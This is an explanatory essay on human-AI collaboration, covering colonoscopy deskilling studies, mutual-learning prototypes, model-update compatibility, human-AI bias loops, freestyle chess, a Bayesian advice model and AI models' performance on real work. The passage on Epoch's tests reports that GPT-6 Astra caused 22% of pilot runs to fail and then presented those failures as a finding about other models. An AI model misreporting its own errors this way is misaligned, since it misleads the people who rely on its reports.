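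Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. The study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test that explanation. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those initial rates had been high partly by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

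A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used detection software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They measured how often doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres:

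| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better at finding polyps while they used the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, they showed no clear gain once they stopped using it, so the study didn't show that the software had taught them to find more polyps themselves. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

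The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. But their trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. For the less experienced doctors, the adjusted result is compatible with a final detection rate from about 27% to 39%. Those doctors also had about 17 months more practice by the last stage, which should have improved their skills anyway. The trial had no group that never used AI, so it cannot show whether the software slowed or sped up that improvement.

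*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, treats the evidence of lost skill as only a "signal" from a single study. Budzyń and two co-authors likewise call their own work "hypothesis-generating" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, their reply to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that losing a skill is not always harmful. A doctor who spends less effort looking for growths may spend more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. The loss becomes dangerous when the AI fails, misses something or is unavailable. They recommend practising regularly with the AI switched off, and checking performance separately with and without it.

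### A system designed for learning in both directions

In *Toward a Hybrid Intelligence System in Customer Service*, Wiethof and Bittner (2022) built a prototype meant to teach its users and learn from them. They designed it for an organisation that sells internships and volunteer projects abroad. While an employee chatted with a customer, an assistant called Charlie listed the customer's interests, proposed suitable projects and suggested answers from a list of common questions. The employee could use, edit or ignore each suggestion, add missing information and mark answers as "helpful" or "not helpful".

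Experienced employees were meant to teach Charlie, which would then pass some of their knowledge on to beginners. Employees could state their level of experience so that the system could give more weight to experts. They could also stop it from learning from their conversations.

In the test, 31 experts and 30 novices used the prototype for about 20 minutes. They answered the same ten questions before and after, for a maximum of 16 points. Novices gained 5.43 points on average and experts 1.16.

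As for the machine's learning, the researchers measured only whether people felt they could teach it. Experts rated this at 5.19 out of 7 and novices at 4.50, a difference that could be due to chance. Charlie could not actually learn, because a hidden person played the part of its language software, following set rules and occasionally making deliberate mistakes to imitate real software.

Even the human result is limited, because the novices may have remembered the questions from the first test, and no comparison group simply read the list of common questions for 20 minutes. Nobody tested the novices again weeks later. Both groups said they would like to keep teaching Charlie, with ratings of about 5.2 out of 7, but intentions are a poor guide to whether people will still click "helpful" after six months. Wiethof states that assessing the machine's technical performance was outside the scope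 of the whole dissertation. The work therefore offers a detailed design for mutual learning but no evidence that the full cycle works.

### Better machines and outdated expectations

A machine that learns will change, and its users may not notice. Suppose a forum's model is right on 80 of 100 messages and wrong on the 20 sarcastic ones. An experienced moderator knows this, judges the sarcastic messages personally and gets 18 of them right. Together, the moderator and the model judge 98 of the 100 messages correctly.

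An update then raises the model's accuracy to 90. It now gets all the sarcastic messages right but makes ten new mistakes on messages that contain slang. The moderator still overrules it on sarcasm and still trusts it on everything else:

| | Model alone | Moderator and model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 98 |
| Just after the update | 90 | 88 |
| After the moderator adapts | 90 | 99 |

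The last row shows the result if the moderator learns to check the slang messages and gets nine of the ten right. How long this takes depends on feedback, and a moderator who never finds out the right answers may never adapt.

In an online experiment, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019) showed that a more accurate update can make the team perform worse. They measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the forum example, this is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on the three prediction tasks they tested.

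Their remedy is to change the training so that errors on cases the old model got right count extra:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ protects users' expectations but may reduce accuracy. If moderators have not learned where the old model fails, they have no expectations to protect, and the forum might as well install the most accurate version. If they have learned this, the forum could also tell them what changed and show them examples of the new mistakes.

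### Biases that feed each other

Learning in both directions can also spread errors. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. "Sad" was the right answer for half the groups, but people chose it for 53%. An AI trained on their answers chose it for 65%.

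A machine-learning model can enlarge a small bias because it is trained to give the answer that is most often correct. If people label truly ambiguous faces "sad" 53% of the time, a model that always answers "sad" will match their labels more often than one that copies their 53–47 split.

New participants then worked with the biased AI and became more likely to see the faces as sad. The AI influenced them more than other people's answers did. If someone trained the next model on these participants' judgements, it would start with a larger bias than the first model did.

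The same process can also help people. In another task, participants who interacted with an accurate AI became more accurate. Mutual learning therefore strengthens whatever people and machines pass on to each other, so the system needs outside information to tell improvement from shared error. A hospital might use biopsy results, and a forum might have separate moderators label a sample of messages without seeing the model's decisions.

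### What joint records conceal

Most organisations keep only the final decision, which does not show what the person or the machine would have decided alone. Suppose a forum's moderators, working alone, would judge 30 of 100 messages abusive. A model flags 40, and the moderators accept all its classifications. The forum's records now show 40 messages that humans appear to have judged abusive. If the forum retrains the model on these records, the model will learn from its own answers, which will seem to have human support.

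The Polish centres could measure the fall in doctors' unaided performance only because the software was off on some days. If they had used it for every examination, they might have seen detection fall from 28.4% to about 25.3%, but nobody would have known that doctors working alone now managed only 22.4%.

Asking people for their answer before showing them the machine's advice helps, but it may not reveal how well they would do without any machine. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. People who know help is coming may look less carefully the first time.

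### How to measure learning on both sides

None of these studies measured how both sides learned over several months. The Go research covers decades of human play but does not test whether programs learned from the new human moves. The colonoscopy studies measured doctors, and Wiethof and Bittner measured 20 minutes of human learning. Their earlier review of 33 publications on mutual learning found no consistent set of measures for either side.

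A good study would randomly assign people to work without a machine, with a machine that stays the same, or with one that learns from them. Comparing the first two groups would show how using a machine affects human skill. Comparing the last two would show whether the machine's learning brings any further benefit. The researchers would need to record:

| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
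| Each person's performance without the machine, at the start and every few months | Whether people gain or lose skill |
| Every version of the machine on the same unseen cases | Whether the machine improves, and which new errors each update brings |
| The person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final decision | Who influenced whom |
| Correct answers from a source independent of both | Whether the two are improving or only agreeing more |
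| Results just after each update and several weeks later | Whether people adapt to the new version |

Such a study would need nearly 1,400 examinations in each group or period to have an 80% chance of picking up a rise in polyp detection from 30% to 35%. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial performed 678 examinations before using AI and 476 afterwards.

As a smaller first step, an organisation could test each new version of the machine on a fixed set of old cases and switch the machine off on randomly chosen days. Where switching it off might harm patients, doctors could instead read stored images without its help.

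## Does the human contribution last as machines improve?

On tasks with clear right answers, people contribute less as machines improve, although they can still add something after the machine has overtaken them. Chess players were among the first to test this, holding tournaments in the 2000s in which people, computers and teams of both could compete.

### Freestyle chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov then introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game. Freestyle chess, which began in 2004, also allows teams, and some entrants let an engine play alone.

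The best-known tournament took place online in June 2005. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two powerful Hydra machines, built with special chess hardware, were eliminated in the main section. With four players left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer. Days later, two American amateurs with three computers beat teams of strong grandmasters to win the event, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). The amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had US ratings of 1685 and 1398. Without a computer, a player rated 1685 should score about 1% against a grandmaster rated 2500.

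The result cannot separate the amateurs' method from their equipment or their luck. Kasparov later credited the win to their better process for working with their computers, and people often retell it as proof that method matters more than skill. But the grandmasters also had computers, and nobody tested how the amateurs' three machines would have done on their own. A knockout is also decided by a small number of games, though the win was probably not pure luck, since ChessBase reports that Cramton reached the final of the eighth tournament too.

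Engines playing alone did better in later tournaments. The team of Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won the third Freestyle tournament. Three copies of Rybka playing alone reached the tie-breaks for the final, but none got through (Nickel, *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, 2006). In June 2007 a 32-processor machine called Mission Control, also playing alone, came first in a qualifying stage with 112 participants (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). It then came sixth in the ten-player final, which Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

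By 2007, a machine alone could finish ahead of most human-computer teams but not the best ones. It is unclear how much the winners owed to human judgement, because entrants used different hardware and Rajlich knew the leading engine better than anyone. Engines have since become far stronger, and even programs on phones now beat the best human players. The tournament results do not show whether human-computer teams can still beat the top engines.

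### A model of advice from an improving machine

Chess players and engines see the same board, so a person can help only by judging it differently. In most other work, each side also has some information that the other lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models what happens in such work as the machine improves and a person keeps making the final decision. It starts from an equation:

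benefit of advice = value of what the machine adds − loss from how the person uses it

The benefit of a machine's advice is how much it reduces the person's average error. The value of what the machine adds is how much that error would fall if the person combined the advice perfectly with their own knowledge. This value can differ greatly from the machine's accuracy alone. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a machine use separate evidence to look for it. Each detects 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. If only one of them has assessed a patient, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both have assessed the patient and both results are positive, the chance is 83%.

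The loss comes from correlation neglect, or double counting shared evidence, which also misled the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. The harm depends on information overlap. If a machine bases its estimate on ten clues and a doctor already knows six, the overlap is 60%.

The model measures information by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate. Let *B* be the background information that everyone has, *P* the person's own information, *A* the machine's, and *T* the sum of all three. The average squared errors are:

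- person alone: 1 / (*B* + *P*)
- machine alone: 1 / (*B* + *A*)
- person with advice: 1 / *T* + 2 × overlap × *A* / *T*²

In the last formula, 1 / *T* is the error if the person and the machine really had separate evidence. The rest is the penalty for overlap. Here are the errors when *B* and *P* are both 1 and the overlap is 67%:

| Machine's information (*A*) | Person alone | Machine alone | Person with advice | Person who uses advice perfectly |
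|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

The weakest machine makes the person's judgement worse. Its advice could reduce the person's error by 0.009, but double counting adds 0.020, so the error rises from 0.500 to 0.511. The middle machine produces synergy, even though it is slightly worse than the person. The strongest machine helps the person most, but it would be more accurate alone than the two are together.

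Other levels of overlap lead to different paths. With *B* and *P* still at 1, the best choice changes as follows:

| Overlap | Weak machine | Intermediate machine | Strong machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Person with advice | Person with advice | Machine alone, once *A* exceeds 1.55 |
| Medium (67%) | Person alone | Person with advice, once *A* exceeds 0.68 | Machine alone, once *A* exceeds 1.10 |
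| High (85%) | Person alone | Person alone | Machine alone, once *A* exceeds 1 |

When the overlap is below 50%, most of what the machine contributes is new, so advice helps however weak the machine is. When the overlap is above 75% in this example, double counting does so much harm that advice is never the best choice, and the organisation should replace the person with the machine as soon as the machine has more information. At lower levels of overlap, the machine has to be clearly better than the person before it should replace them, because it must also outperform the person with advice, who does better than the person alone.

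### What would change the model's forecast

The forecast depends most on the assumption that people never learn to use the machine better. In this model, someone who used the advice perfectly would never do worse than the machine alone, as the last column of the first table illustrates. The machine alone eventually outperforms people using its advice, but only because it improves while they keep counting the same evidence twice. Training people, or giving them a display that separates new evidence from what they already know, could therefore extend the period in which they improve decisions. Designers could also reduce the overlap in evidence by training machines to predict what people miss.

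The model also keeps the overlap fixed as the machine improves. This is reasonable if a better machine extracts more from the same kinds of data, because the proportion of its clues that the human already has will stay roughly constant. The overlap changes if the machine gets a new kind of data. If the bank in the earlier loan example gave its lending software access to letters, the news that the applicant's employer was about to close would no longer be available only to the officer.

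The paper concludes that automation is inevitable if machines keep improving and people don't. But the machine in the model can use only the data available to it. If a nurse learns a great deal from examining and talking to patients, and little of it enters their records, the machine may run out of useful data before it can outperform a nurse who has its advice. Automation would then never become the best choice, even if the nurse never learned to use the machine better.

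The model includes only one of the mistakes that real users make. The radiologists also gave the machine's evidence far too little weight, and the online fact-checkers trusted their own too much. The paper does not measure overlap in any real job, so its thresholds illustrate how the forces interact but do not predict when a particular profession will reach them.

### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

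In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues used real decisions from their fact-checking experiment to estimate what would happen if OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. They did not need new participants, because the experiment had already shown how often people are right when they see a given probability. They asked Sol for the probability that each of 5,000 statements was true, calibrated its answers and worked out who should decide each case.

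| Machine | Machine decides all | People decide all, with its prediction | Best division of cases | Share of cases given to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

When Sol can search the web, the best design still gives people about one case in seven, but they add very little accuracy. The gain over full automation, calculated before rounding, falls from 2.3 percentage points with GPT-4o to 0.4 with Sol. Out of 1,000 statements, people working with GPT-4o would judge 455 and add about 23 right answers, or one for every 20 judgements. With Sol, they would judge 139 and add about four, or one for every 35. If human time is expensive, a bank or newspaper might reasonably choose full automation.

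The gain shrinks because Sol's probabilities are seldom close to 50%, where people beat the machine by the widest margin. Most of the statements that would be passed to people have probabilities near 33% or 69%, the edges of the range in which people do better.

Requiring a person to make every decision also becomes worse for performance as machines improve. People who saw GPT-4o's predictions would do 0.8 points better than the machine alone, but with Sol and web access they would do 3.4 points worse.

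Even the gain of 0.4 points may be too high. The calculation assumes that people respond to a given probability, such as 60%, in the same way and are right equally often whichever machine it comes from. But the participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they had information that it lacked. A statement that Sol still rates at 60% after its own search will probably be hard for people with a search engine too.

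Sol's accuracy is also uncertain. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. If those 20 are typical, Sol's real error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%. But Sol could in principle have found the database of answers online, although its many apparent errors suggest that it did not rely on the database.

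### Work that machines cannot yet finish

Machines still need more help with long, loosely defined work than with judging whether a statement is true, which takes a person less than a minute. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

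Some of the mistakes would mislead anyone who read only the conclusions. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' responses that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. The models Epoch tested did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped one basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.

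A November 2026 follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six newer models. None met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

Checking a model's work may become harder as models improve. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. Noticing that a well-written research plan addresses the wrong question takes more expertise than looking up a false date.

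The gap between AI agents and human professionals is closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects, such as animations and architectural designs, is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

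These tests compare machines with people and do not measure how well the two work together. If a model meets 65% of a task's requirements, a person may be able to finish the rest quickly, or may spend longer finding and fixing the model's mistakes than they would have spent doing the whole task themselves. Finding out which happens would require timing people with and without the model.

### Reasons that accuracy does not measure

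A test of accuracy covers only the facts that someone recorded. A loan officer may learn from a phone call that an applicant is about to lose their job, and a doctor may notice that a patient is too confused to follow a treatment plan. A machine's high score on past records doesn't measure how well it would handle such cases without these facts. But the person who has the information need not make the decision. The officer could enter the news about the job and let the model revise its estimate, which may work better if the officer tends to overreact to such news, as many of the bail judges did to dramatic cases.

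People also disagree about what a good decision is. In the Spanish breast screening trial, the new process found one more cancer per 1,000 women but recalled 14.8% more women for further tests. Two doctors can accept both figures and still disagree about whether the change is worthwhile. A more accurate machine could improve the figures, but it could not settle how much worry and testing of healthy women is acceptable for one more early diagnosis.

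Values of this kind often require people to set the rules rather than judge every case. A screening programme can choose its cut-off once, publish its reasons and review the choice each year. Other choices belong to the person affected. A patient may prefer a less effective treatment with milder side effects, and nobody can make that choice for them by averaging over past patients. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using politically neutral statements and assuming that everyone wanted the right classification. They note that politically charged statements might need a different design, because the people checking them may have other aims.

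Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. Someone who loses a benefit or is refused bail may want a person to explain the decision, listen to an objection and answer for any mistake. Agarwal and colleagues allow for a possible "societal preference for humans to make final decisions". By their figures, with Sol and web access, letting people decide everything would mean about 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than full automation. A society might accept that increase in a criminal court but not in a cancer screening programme, where each extra error could be fatal.

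However, accountability does not always require a person to make each decision. A hospital could make a named doctor responsible for a screening system's results and give that doctor the data to monitor its errors, the power to switch it off and a duty to hear complaints. That doctor would have more control over the outcome than an employee who approves 500 automated decisions an hour and takes the blame when one is wrong.
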